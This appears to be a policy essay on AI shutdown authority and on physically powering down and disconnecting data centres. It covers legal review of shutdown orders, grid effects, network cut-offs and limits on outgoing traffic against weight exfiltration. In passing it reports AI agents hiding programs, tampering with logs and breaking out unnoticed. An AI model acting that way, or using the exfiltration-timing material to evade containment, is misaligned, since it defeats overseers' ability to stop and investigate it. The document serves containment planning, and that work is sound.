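The US House of Representatives bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules on companies' shutdown controls, but not when issuing an order. Its proportionality rule is based only on the incident, so a Secretary could read the law as allowing a broad shutdown after a grave incident even if a narrower one would work. Congress could address this by requiring officials to state in writing which measure would halt the incident with the least disruption, a question that Feldgoise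 and colleagues pose.

A better law would give tenants their own rights. Operators could keep a current list of the tenants in each hall, with emergency contacts, which officials would have to consult before cutting power to a building. A tenant could then ask a judge for a copy of its data within a day or two. Somebody would have to screen the copies first, because an AI agent might have hidden programs among the tenants' files, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

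### The danger of political misuse

The June order against Anthropic is the best available example of how a shutdown power might work without these safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The company had 90 minutes, according to *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026).

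The two sides disagreed about the basic facts, and no independent body ever decided who was right. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious "jailbreak", a way round the model's safety controls. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in the company. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had never received details of a jailbreak that produced a harmful result (Maldonado, 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*). The government presented its evidence only verbally. After private negotiations, it lifted the controls on 30 June without publishing a standard or explaining what had satisfied it.

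Anthropic was in a separate legal fight with the same administration. The company had objected to military use of its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The Washington think tank CEPA notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the model went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

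None of this proves that the order was political, because a government can dislike a company and still have a sound reason to act against it. But customers and courts had no way to tell whether this order had one. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every newly found vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim". A company could exploit such a power by complaining about a rival.

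An appeal would have been difficult because Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of government agencies. Anthropic would have had to rely largely on constitutional arguments or claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The claim about Commerce's powers had some force. Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and that the House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to such use. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had.

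Lisa Klaassen and Frazier ask who should use a kill switch, on what and when. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies this more fully than export law does, but it provides no independent decision-maker before the court stage. The President can dismiss the Secretary and both officials whom the Secretary would have to consult. Public fear could add to the pressure on all three. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

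Maldonado proposes written notice, a chance to respond, fixed deadlines and an appeal. Unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe, the government would first disclose a flaw to the company in confidence and give it time to fix it. It might then restrict one dangerous ability or limit access to trusted users, and order a full shutdown only if those steps failed. The June dispute ended with a similar partial measure, when Mythos 5 returned for about 100 vetted American institutions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also criticises the lack of a trusted process for evaluating such risks. Maldonado's steps suit a flaw that someone might exploit, but they would be too slow for an agent that was already attacking a hospital.

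Maldonado would also make the government show that a model's dangerous ability was not already available in foreign or openly released models. This would make it harder to single out a disfavoured company, because officials would have to explain why they had left similar models alone. But if five models could all design a dangerous virus, each developer could defend itself by pointing to the other four. Requiring officials to publish a comparison, without making it decisive, would avoid that problem.

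Political favouritism can also protect a company. A president might refuse to order the shutdown of an ally's data centre, and neither the American bill nor NC12 lets anyone else demand such an order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Those measures would have to require officials to explain publicly any decision not to act on a credible warning.

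### An international review panel

An international inspectorate would need its own review panel, since operators could not count on a friendly national court. The MIRI treaty drafts do not provide one for companies, even though their rule on powering off chips puts the burden of proof on the operator.

A calculation shows why the standard of proof should depend on how long an order lasts. Let C be the loss a mistaken stop would cause, H the harm a justified stop would prevent, and p the probability that the danger is real. Stopping is better on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is greater than C ÷ (C + H).

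Suppose a shutdown costs $137 million a day, the revenue of the large company described earlier, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger were real. To justify a one-day stop, p must be above about 12%. The threshold rises to 49% for seven days and 80% for 30 days. These figures correspond roughly to three legal standards: reasonable grounds, more likely than not, and clear and convincing evidence.

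Counting harm to tenants, which the calculation leaves out, would raise the thresholds. The thresholds also depend heavily on the size of the predicted harm. If the shutdown would prevent $100 billion of harm, even a 30-day stop needs a probability of only about 4%. Inspectors could then justify almost any order by predicting a catastrophe, so the panel should require evidence of the danger's severity as well as its likelihood.

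A panel could work to the following timetable.

| Stage | Who decides | What the inspectorate must show | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate order | Two senior inspectors from different countries | Reasonable grounds, in writing | After 72 hours, unless a judge confirms it |
| Within 72 hours | One judge on call | Reasonable grounds, and no narrower measure that would work | On day 7, unless the panel confirms it |
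| By day 7 | Three judges, after hearing the operator, the developer and tenants | Danger more likely than not | On day 30, unless the panel renews it |
| By day 30, then monthly | The same three judges | Clear and convincing evidence | After another 30 days, unless the panel renews it |

If orders expired automatically, the inspectorate would be under pressure to act, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act puts that pressure on the company. But a government could then free a dangerous system by delaying the judges. The treaty could reduce this risk by keeping several judges on call and letting any one of them confirm the immediate order. No judge should come from the operator's country or from the country that made the accusation. Under Euratom's rules, an appeal automatically suspends an order. The treaty should not allow this, but the judge on call could suspend or narrow an order at any time.

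Secret evidence would be harder to handle because the United States and China would not want to share intelligence with each other's judges. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who can see secret evidence and challenge it for a person who cannot. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that the person must still know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. An AI panel could use the same method and, as in *Kadi*, ignore any evidence that a government refused to show the panel. The most important evidence would often be the operator's own logs, so there would be less to hide than in a terrorism case, and the main secret might be how to exploit a security flaw.

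The panel's decisions would also need to take effect without another political vote. After the first *Kadi* judgment, the Security Council appointed an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. Sixty days is much too long for a data centre, but this kind of default is useful because one hostile government cannot block the result alone.

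Finally, operators and bystanders need someone they can sue. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and an American appeals court ruled in 2016 that victims could not sue the United Nations. An operator with a strong claim against an AI inspectorate could also be unable to sue unless the treaty waived immunity.

The law of the sea provides a more generous model, making the International Seabed Authority liable to its mining contractors for the actual damage its wrongful acts cause. But mistakenly shutting down a large AI company for a week could cost nearly $1 billion, roughly twice the regular annual budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI inspectorate could not pay that from its own funds. European courts have sometimes awarded far less than a company lost. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company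 that the EU had wrongly sanctioned, claimed millions of euros and received €50,000.

Under American law on chemical weapons inspections, a company can sue the US government in an American court if an international inspector's actions take its property without compensation. An AI treaty could require every member to accept the same liability for shutdowns on its territory, and let members recover the compensation from a common fund if the inspectorate was at fault. Operators and their tenants could then bring their claims in a court they already knew.

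## How can a data centre be powered down safely?

A careful shutdown would leave operators and tenants with fewer losses to claim for. It takes more work than cutting the grid supply, because engineers design most data centres to keep running when the grid fails.

### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre usually takes its electricity from a high-voltage transmission line, which in Northern Virginia often runs at 230,000 volts. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, then divides the supply among the buildings, where smaller transformers bring it down to a few hundred volts.

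Electricity reaches the computers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over the instant the grid voltage drops. Panels and metal bars then carry the power to the racks, where equipment converts it from alternating to direct current. Regulators beside each chip reduce the voltage to around one volt.

UPS designs vary in ways that matter in a shutdown. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability rules for the continent's power grids. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, each with its own battery bank, and small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, which keeps the power flowing while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

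A 100-megawatt site would need 20 to 50 central battery units, or at least 25,000 small ones in the racks. Technicians could isolate 50 central units by hand. If the batteries are in the racks, opening the breaker that feeds a hall leaves every rack running on its own battery for a few minutes.

### Why opening the grid breaker is not enough

If a utility opens the breaker at the substation, the chips keep running without interruption on backup power. Batteries take the load at once, diesel generators start, usually within a minute, and automatic switches move the site over to them.

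A site drawing 100 megawatts uses about 8.3 megawatt-hours (100 × 5 ÷ 60) in five minutes on batteries, roughly what the batteries of 100 electric cars hold. Five minutes gives the generators plenty of time to start.

Running the same site on diesel for 48 hours takes 4,800 megawatt-hours. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns around 40% of that into electricity, so the site would burn about 1.2 million litres, or 35 road tankers of fuel. It would need 40 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store more. Operators can also order deliveries, so an authority waiting for the fuel to run out would have to stop the tankers too.

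Colgan and colleagues note that backup power has already kept data centres running without the grid. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024. On 22 July 2026, a fault on one transmission line led data centres there to move about 3,800 megawatts of demand to their own supplies within moments. In July 2024, after a similar fault, they moved about 1,500 megawatts, most of which stayed off the grid for hours.

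The American government has relied on data centres' ability to run on backup power. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Some AI sites are easier to switch off than others. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid supply at its new Fairwater site in Atlanta was dependable enough to do without generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips. Opening the grid breaker there should stop the chips immediately. A power cut during a training run also disrupts a developer much less than a power cut would disrupt a bank, because training can resume from the last saved checkpoint.

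Other sites have no grid breaker to open. The law firm Troutman (2026) describes "island-moded" data centres that take all their power from a private plant on the site or nearby. Investors know little about how reliable these sites are, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), so there may be fewer of them than AI companies hope. An order to the local utility would not cut the power to such a site. The authority would have to approach whoever runs the private plant, and would need an up-to-date diagram of the electrical system to know what to ask for.

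### An orderly shutdown

The operator can avoid most of the damage by shutting down the computers first and working outwards, disabling the backup supplies before disconnecting the grid. The times below are published figures where available, and otherwise rough estimates for a 100-megawatt site.

| Step | Reason for doing it at this point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Identify critical tenants and move their services | A hospital cannot copy its records from a dead server | Minutes with a working second site, days without one |
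| Stop accepting new work | New jobs would otherwise start on any chips that became free | Seconds |
| Save checkpoints and logs | Memory loses its contents when the power goes | Seconds to minutes |
| Stop the running jobs | Programs need a moment to finish writing files | 30 seconds by default in Kubernetes, a common program for managing servers |
| Power off the servers | Removes almost all of the demand for electricity and cooling | Several minutes |
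| Isolate batteries and generators | They would start up if the grid supply went first | Perhaps an hour or more, for 60 to 90 large units |
| Turn off the cooling, then open the grid breaker | Hot equipment and coolant need time to cool | Minutes after the last server |

Moving tenants could take longer than all the other steps together. In the shared building described earlier, the operator may be able to shut down only the AI hall and leave the other tenants' circuits and cooling on. If the halls share a UPS or a cooling loop, the hospital has to move its systems elsewhere. It can switch over in minutes if it already has a live copy at another site, but it may need days to rebuild if it has only backup files. The authority would then have to decide whether the shutdown could safely be delayed that long.

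Even a very large training checkpoint can be saved in minutes. A checkpoint is much bigger than the finished model because it includes extra numbers that the training method needs, and it typically takes up about 14 bytes per parameter in total. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, that is about 39 terabytes, which a storage system writing 100 gigabytes a second would save in six and a half minutes. Meta has said that the storage it used to train its Llama 3 models could sustain two terabytes a second, which would cut the time to 20 seconds.

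Cloud customers already cope with notice this short. Amazon gives two minutes' warning before it takes back a discounted "spot" server, and Google gives 30 seconds. Developers who use these servers write software that saves its work and stops in that time. The same software would make a stop order easier to obey.

The logs need more care than the checkpoint. Staff should copy them to storage that neither the AI system nor the developer's ordinary accounts can alter, because OpenAI's agents tampered with logs in July. Investigators may also want to copy the memory of a few machines before anyone turns them off, because this could show which programs an agent was running and which passwords it held.

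Shutting down a server through software does not turn it off completely. A small controller on its circuit board keeps running as long as the server has power, and anyone with the right password can use it to restart the machine remotely. Staff therefore also have to cut the power to the racks.

They then turn each generator's control from "automatic" to "off" and open the breakers between the batteries and the machines. Industrial electricians normally padlock every switch they open, so that a colleague who doesn't know about the work cannot close it. Inspectors could add their own locks and seals, which would also help prove that the machines were off.

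Cooling has to stay on until the computers are off because modern racks heat up fast. If the heat had nowhere to go, a rack that draws 120 kilowatts and has 50 litres of water in its cooling pipes would warm that water by 30 degrees Celsius in under a minute. The chips would slow down and then switch themselves off, but an operator shouldn't rely on thousands of them doing so correctly. Fire alarms, emergency lighting and door controls should stay on even after the cooling stops.

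The orderly method gives an AI system that is already doing harm time to react. If an agent is attacking hospitals, the operator should cut the AI hall's network links first and leave the other tenants connected. It could then spend an hour on the rest of the shutdown. It could also skip the new checkpoint and rely on the previous one.

### The emergency power-off button

Some computer rooms have a button that turns almost everything off at once. The US National Electrical Code, which most states adopt as law, allows more flexible wiring in a computer room that has a control for disconnecting the electronic equipment and the room's own cooling. The control must also disconnect the backup (UPS) batteries from the machines. It is mainly meant to let firefighters enter without risking electrocution.

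The emergency power-off button is the closest thing in an ordinary data centre to the kill switch that politicians describe. It cuts power within seconds, and the backup supplies cannot restore it. But each button usually covers one room or zone, so a large campus might have dozens of them or none. Many operators follow stricter wiring rules so that they don't have to fit one, because someone could press it by accident and cut off every customer in the room.

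A sudden loss of power can leave databases and files half-written, and it erases anything held only in memory. Disks and power supplies that have run for years may not start again. Equipment under heavy load also loses its cooling while it is still hot. Cutting the power reduces the risk of shock and fire for people in the room, but it gives no warning to people elsewhere who depend on the servers.

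Restoring power to a data centre can do more harm than cutting it. In May 2017 an engineer cut the power at a British Airways data centre near Heathrow. The head of the airline's parent company said the serious damage came when the power returned in an uncontrolled way. The failure disrupted about 75,000 passengers' journeys.

An orderly shutdown protects data and hardware much better than an abrupt one, but it exposes staff to different dangers. They have to operate dozens of high-power switches, and a battery stays live after they disconnect it. A faulty or badly handled switch can cause an arc flash, an explosive burst of current through the air. In September 2025 a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving UPS batteries. It disabled hundreds of public services and destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup.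 An authority that orders a shutdown at night should let the operator call in qualified electricians, unless people are in immediate danger.

### When a very large load vanishes

Even a shutdown that does no damage inside the data centre can disrupt the electricity grid. Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at each moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the surplus energy makes the generators spin faster, which raises the frequency of the supply above its normal 60 hertz (cycles a second). Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Power stations already running at their minimum output cannot reduce it further, according to POWER Magazine.

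At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, Northern Virginia suddenly lost 1,500 megawatts of electricity demand. Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for a loss of demand this large. A device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning had failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, and each attempt briefly pulled the voltage down again. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

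A UPS can cover dips that short and then return its load to the grid. But many of the data centres had controls that moved them to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept them there until somebody switched them back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at that moment. The utility had not disconnected any of these customers.

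The grid withstood the loss of demand. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, while voltage rose to 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which are normally used to raise it. NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres, and that reconnecting a lot of demand too quickly could also cause problems.

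The July 2026 event was two and a half times as large. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington DC, reported that data centres dropped 2,970 megawatts after a line failed. The resulting rise in voltage led other data centres to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, inside the 30 that NERC's standards allow. Lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*.

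The second wave matters for planning a shutdown because if an authority stopped one large site abruptly, the jump in voltage could push neighbouring sites onto diesel generators, even though they had nothing to do with the emergency.

The 824 megawatts of computing equipment at Abilene amount to a little over half the demand lost in 2024. If two such campuses stopped together, the loss would match that event, and if five did, it would exceed the one in 2026. Meta has said that its Hyperion site could eventually reach 5,000 megawatts. The margin is smaller in Texas, which has its own grid. ERCOT, the company that runs it, has estimated that losing about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once could push the frequency to 60.4 hertz, close to the level at which power stations start to disconnect. Stopping three campuses the size of Abilene at once would remove nearly that much demand.

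A software command that stopped every job at Abilene in the same second would also shock the grid, even if nobody touched a breaker, because idle chips use far less power than busy ones. Reducing the load by 100 megawatts a minute would take about eight minutes. Some of Nvidia's newer chips have a feature that lowers their power use gradually when a job ends. If a stop order covers a model that runs at many sites, the authority should warn the grid operators and then stagger the shutdowns.

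A data centre with its own power plant puts the plant's equipment at risk. Gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis developed cracks, a person familiar with the site told Fortune (2026), and workers installed batteries to smooth swings in power. Jennifer Scanlon, who runs the testing company UL Solutions, said cracks or wear in electrical devices can lead to arc flashes that may damage AI chips.

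These figures are also a reason not to have one central switch for many data centres. A hacker or rogue official who gained control of it could disconnect several thousand megawatts of load at once, perhaps repeatedly. Separate controls at each site, with a built-in limit on how quickly the load can fall, would be slower but much safer.

### From advice to binding rules

NERC has so far responded to the Virginia events mostly with advice. It sent grid companies recommendations in September 2025 and learned from their replies that they generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. In May 2026 it issued a more urgent alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "Essential Actions". Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the alert carries no penalty for failing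 to act.

Several of NERC's actions would also help with an AI shutdown, though NERC was considering only the grid. Grid planners should find out how fast each site's demand can rise and fall, what generators it has, when it would switch to them, and whether it does AI training, inference or something else. Where possible, companies should test a new site at full load and at no load. Grid operators should also set up direct communication with data centres so they can give instructions in an emergency. An authority that needed to stop a site would want all this information, and would otherwise have to collect it during the crisis.

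On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to submit mandatory reliability standards for computing sites by the end of the year (FERC, 2026, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*). The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment cover the connection of new sites, communications, and the settings of protective equipment. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

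This first group of standards will not set how large a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate before disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. Until then, nothing in NERC's standards would prevent a repeat of July 2026. *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Texas has moved faster with its own requirement, and that the first sites built to meet it are about to open. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power equipment to data centres, so he has a commercial interest in such rules.

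### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas also has the best existing model for a law on switching off large data centres, Senate Bill 6. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, four years after a winter storm forced ERCOT to cut power to millions of homes. The law mainly covers sites of 75 megawatts or more. It deals with electricity shortages and does not mention dangerous AI, but it solves some of the same practical problems.

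For a large site that connects after 2025, the utility must have a procedure for reducing the site's demand when ERCOT orders emergency power cuts. The company must install any necessary equipment before connecting. The utility must also consult the company, as far as is feasible, so that they can reduce the load in a coordinated way. Both would then know how to cut the site's power before an emergency began.

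The law also lets ERCOT require large customers with substantial backup generation to use it or cut their demand during a grid emergency, after reasonable notice. A separate voluntary scheme pays customers to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' warning.

Notice periods elsewhere are shorter. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can give cryptocurrency miners two hours' notice to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. Geman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that OpenAI has promised to reduce demand at a planned campus in Georgia by up to 1,000 megawatts when the grid is under strain. The company will agree with utilities on how much power it can give up, how quickly and for how long. Geman adds that a bill in the US Senate would explicitly let states make such limits a condition of grid service.

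Regular cuts of this kind would let operators practise stopping AI work without losing it and learn which jobs can wait. A training run, for example, can pause for an afternoon more easily than a hospital's records system.

As it stands, Senate Bill 6 would not stop a rogue AI. A company could meet the grid's needs by switching its chips to diesel generators, which would leave the AI system running. Older sites, probably including the first buildings at Abilene, also fall outside the rules for new connections. An AI version of the law would have to cover existing sites and require controls that disable the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. It would also have to require regular drills, one hall at a time, because a generator that starts when it shouldn't is much easier to deal with during a test.

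## How is a data centre cut off from its networks?

A large data centre has many links to outside networks, and several companies control them, whereas one breaker can cut the power to a hall. Anyone who wants to disconnect the data centre needs a list of those links and of the people who can shut off each one.

### The links into a large site

Two or more telecoms carriers usually bring fibre into the building along different routes, so that one cut cable cannot take the whole site offline. In a colocation building, the cables end in a "meet-me room", where the operator runs short cables, called cross-connects, from the carriers' equipment to each tenant's. If ordered to disconnect one tenant, the operator could unplug that tenant's cross-connects and leave the other tenants online. An order to a carrier would shut off only that carrier's lines.

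Many sites also connect to an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic directly to one another. The exchange's operator controls the shared switches, but two networks can run a private cable between their own machines, and either network can unplug it.

Private fibre joins a campus to the company's other data centres, and an authority that thought only about the public internet might overlook it. The South Korean carrier KT sells dedicated lines between AI data centres that carry 800 gigabits per second, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. An order to close such a line would go to the carrier that leases it out or to the company that runs the equipment at either end.

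Engineers also need access when the main network fails. A well-designed site therefore has a separate management network, which APNIC's *Out-of-Band network design for service provider networks* (2024) describes as isolated from the network that carries ordinary traffic. It often has its own outside line from a different carrier. The tenant or the operator controls this management network, and a disconnection order has to mention it specifically.

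### From access keys to cables

The methods below run from narrow to broad. The times are rough estimates.

| Method | Who can do it | Speed | Undoing it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke passwords and access keys | Developer or cloud provider | Seconds for one key, an hour or more for a whole service | Issue new keys | Everything on the site, and any account that nobody has listed |
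| Block addresses | Developer, operator or carrier | Minutes | Delete the rule | Traffic to and from all other addresses |
| Withdraw the site's routes | Whoever runs its border routers, or all its carriers together | Minutes | Minutes to hours | The machines, the internal network and private fibre |
| Switch off the border routers | Operator or tenant | Minutes | Perhaps half an hour, if staff can reach them | The machines, the internal network and links with their own equipment |
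| Unplug the fibre | Staff in the building | Seconds per cable, once someone is there | Minutes, if the cables have labels | The machines and the internal network |

Revoking access is the gentlest method, and it can make a model unavailable without disconnecting the data centre. On the day of the June order against Anthropic, a writer in Budapest lost access to Claude Fable 5, but "The connection was fine. The data center was fine" (Traefik Labs' *Anthropic, Fable 5, Mythos 5, and AI Sovereignty*). Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers can reach one model through several companies, so an order that names only the developer may miss a reseller. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check whether any provider was still passing traffic to the two models.

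Blocking an address affects a single computer or group of computers. It suits an attack on one known victim, because a carrier or the data centre can drop all traffic sent to that victim's address. It works badly against an agent that contacts hundreds of organisations.

Withdrawing a site's routes cuts the whole site off from the internet. Every network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses it can deliver to, and routers elsewhere keep constantly updated lists of these announcements. If a network withdraws its announcements, other routers no longer have a route for traffic meant for it.

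Facebook accidentally cut itself off from the internet on 4 October 2021 through a faulty change to its internal network. Martinho and Strickx of Cloudflare describe how the outage looked from outside in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. A burst of route changes began at about 15:40 UTC. By 15:58 Facebook had stopped announcing routes to the servers that translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, and its services became unreachable worldwide. They returned at around 21:20. During the outage, apps and people kept retrying, so name servers around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. Cutting off a popular AI service could cause a similar surge, because so much other software calls it automatically.

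Some of Facebook's other addresses remained reachable throughout. This didn't matter to users, who couldn't find the site anyway, but a containment order would have to cover every block of addresses the data centre uses. Withdrawing routes also mainly stops incoming traffic, so engineers should block outgoing traffic at the border routers as well.

If the site's own engineers won't withdraw the routes, its carriers can refuse to pass them on. The carriers Cogent and Lumen cut their direct ties with Russian networks in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A carrier does this by refusing the other network's traffic or physically disconnecting the hardware (Internet Society, 2022). The Russian networks still had other paths to the rest of the internet, though fewer than before. Carriers can isolate a data centre only if all the carriers serving it act. Colgan and colleagues list the number of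 private firms involved as one of the main reasons a compelled disconnection might fail.

Switching off the border routers avoids having to persuade the carriers. Unplugging the fibre is the most certain method, because a technician can see that a cable is out, whereas a router setting could change back. Some companies sell devices that physically break a connection on command. They respond in milliseconds, according to an SC Media UK article in favour of them. A site could install them in the meet-me room in advance, which would help in an emergency at night.

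### What disconnection preserves and what it leaves running

A network cut stops an agent from reaching new victims and, unlike a power cut, preserves the contents of the chips' memory for investigators. Cooling keeps running, and nobody has to operate high-voltage switches. If the alarm proves false, staff can plug the cables back in.

This makes disconnection a good first step for an official with weak evidence, particularly at a training site. The developer loses little, because the training run continues, and the official gains time to decide whether to cut the power. A site that serves customers loses business immediately, as it would in a power cut.

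Disconnection also leaves a dangerous computation running. An agent cut off from outside networks can still delete logs or damage other users' files on the internal network. The longer the system runs after disconnection, the less investigators can trust what they find. Staff should isolate the affected racks from the rest of the hall, copy what they need and then stop the jobs.

Engineers may also lock themselves out. During Facebook's outage, employees could not log on to internal tools, and engineers reportedly could not get into data centres to fix the fault, according to *Communications of the ACM*. On 8 July 2022, a configuration error crashed the core network of the Canadian carrier Rogers and cut off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that the company's management network depended on the network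 that had failed. Staff had to travel to the routers, and the company sent them SIM cards from rival operators so they could communicate. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, and the outage lasted 26 hours.

Cooling and electrical equipment need a network too. Cisco, which sells such networks, describes in a blog post, *The Backbone of Modern AI Data Centers*, how they carry power surge warnings and cooling tower readings to the control systems. Cutting only the outside links should leave those controls working inside the building, but an operator that monitors several sites from a remote control room would no longer see a pump fail.

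Xona Partners recommended that carriers separate the management network from the data network, and Rogers did so. Under a containment order, however, a management network with an external line gives a rogue system another way to reach the outside world. It is probably safest to unplug that line as well and run the management network from a room on the site. Qualified people would have to be there before anyone disconnected the cables.

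A network cut can disturb the electricity grid, because chips that serve customers fall idle and draw less power when no requests arrive. Facebook reported that power use dipped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres during its outage. The drop could be much larger at a campus the size of Abilene, so the authority should warn the grid operator about a disconnection too.

### How long the weights take to leave

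If an AI system or a thief is trying to copy a model's weights out of the building, the time available depends on the size of the file and the speed of the link. File sizes are in bytes and link speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 100 billion bits each second, so it can copy a terabyte in 80 seconds.

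| Speed of the link | One terabyte of weights | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 days |

These times assume that the copy uses the whole link. At the two highest speeds, the weights would be copied before an official could finish reading the alert. At 1 gigabit per second, staff on duty could cut the connection in time, but a minister who had to consult colleagues first might not. No government procedure described so far could work in 80 seconds, so a site with fast links needs either an automatic cut-off or a permanent limit on outgoing traffic.

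### Limits on outgoing traffic

Security researchers call such a limit "egress limiting". It relies on a model's weights being far larger than the text the model writes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack.

The same formula can be used to work out the limit needed to keep a model in the building for a given time. For a one-terabyte model and 72 hours, long enough for the first judge in the review process suggested earlier, the limit would have to be about 31 megabits per second. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the July breakout for eleven days, and protecting the same file for that long would take a limit of about 8 megabits per second, roughly what a household needs to stream a film in high definition.

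A limit that low would hurt a commercial service. If a model writes 100 tokens a second for each user, and a token takes about four bytes, 8 megabits per second is enough for about 2,500 people at once. Text compresses well, which raises the number somewhat. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send just a very short answer to a weaker model outside the limit, which would write the full text. The weights compress too, though usually less well, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this could weaken an upload limit. Whoever sets the limit should therefore assume the file is several times smaller than the uncompressed weights.

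Anthropic reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) that it had installed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It called this one of its more experimental measures. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before somebody noticed. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic said the work had already made it find out how data was leaving its systems, which made unusual traffic easier to spot. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining a limit with a rule that a server may send a message only in reply to a request.

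*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March 2026, is much stricter and aims to protect models against the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029. It would keep weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the internet. Hardware would cap the traffic leaving each enclave, so the cap would hold even if an intruder controlled the software. Anything too big for the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though their companies have not necessarily adopted it.

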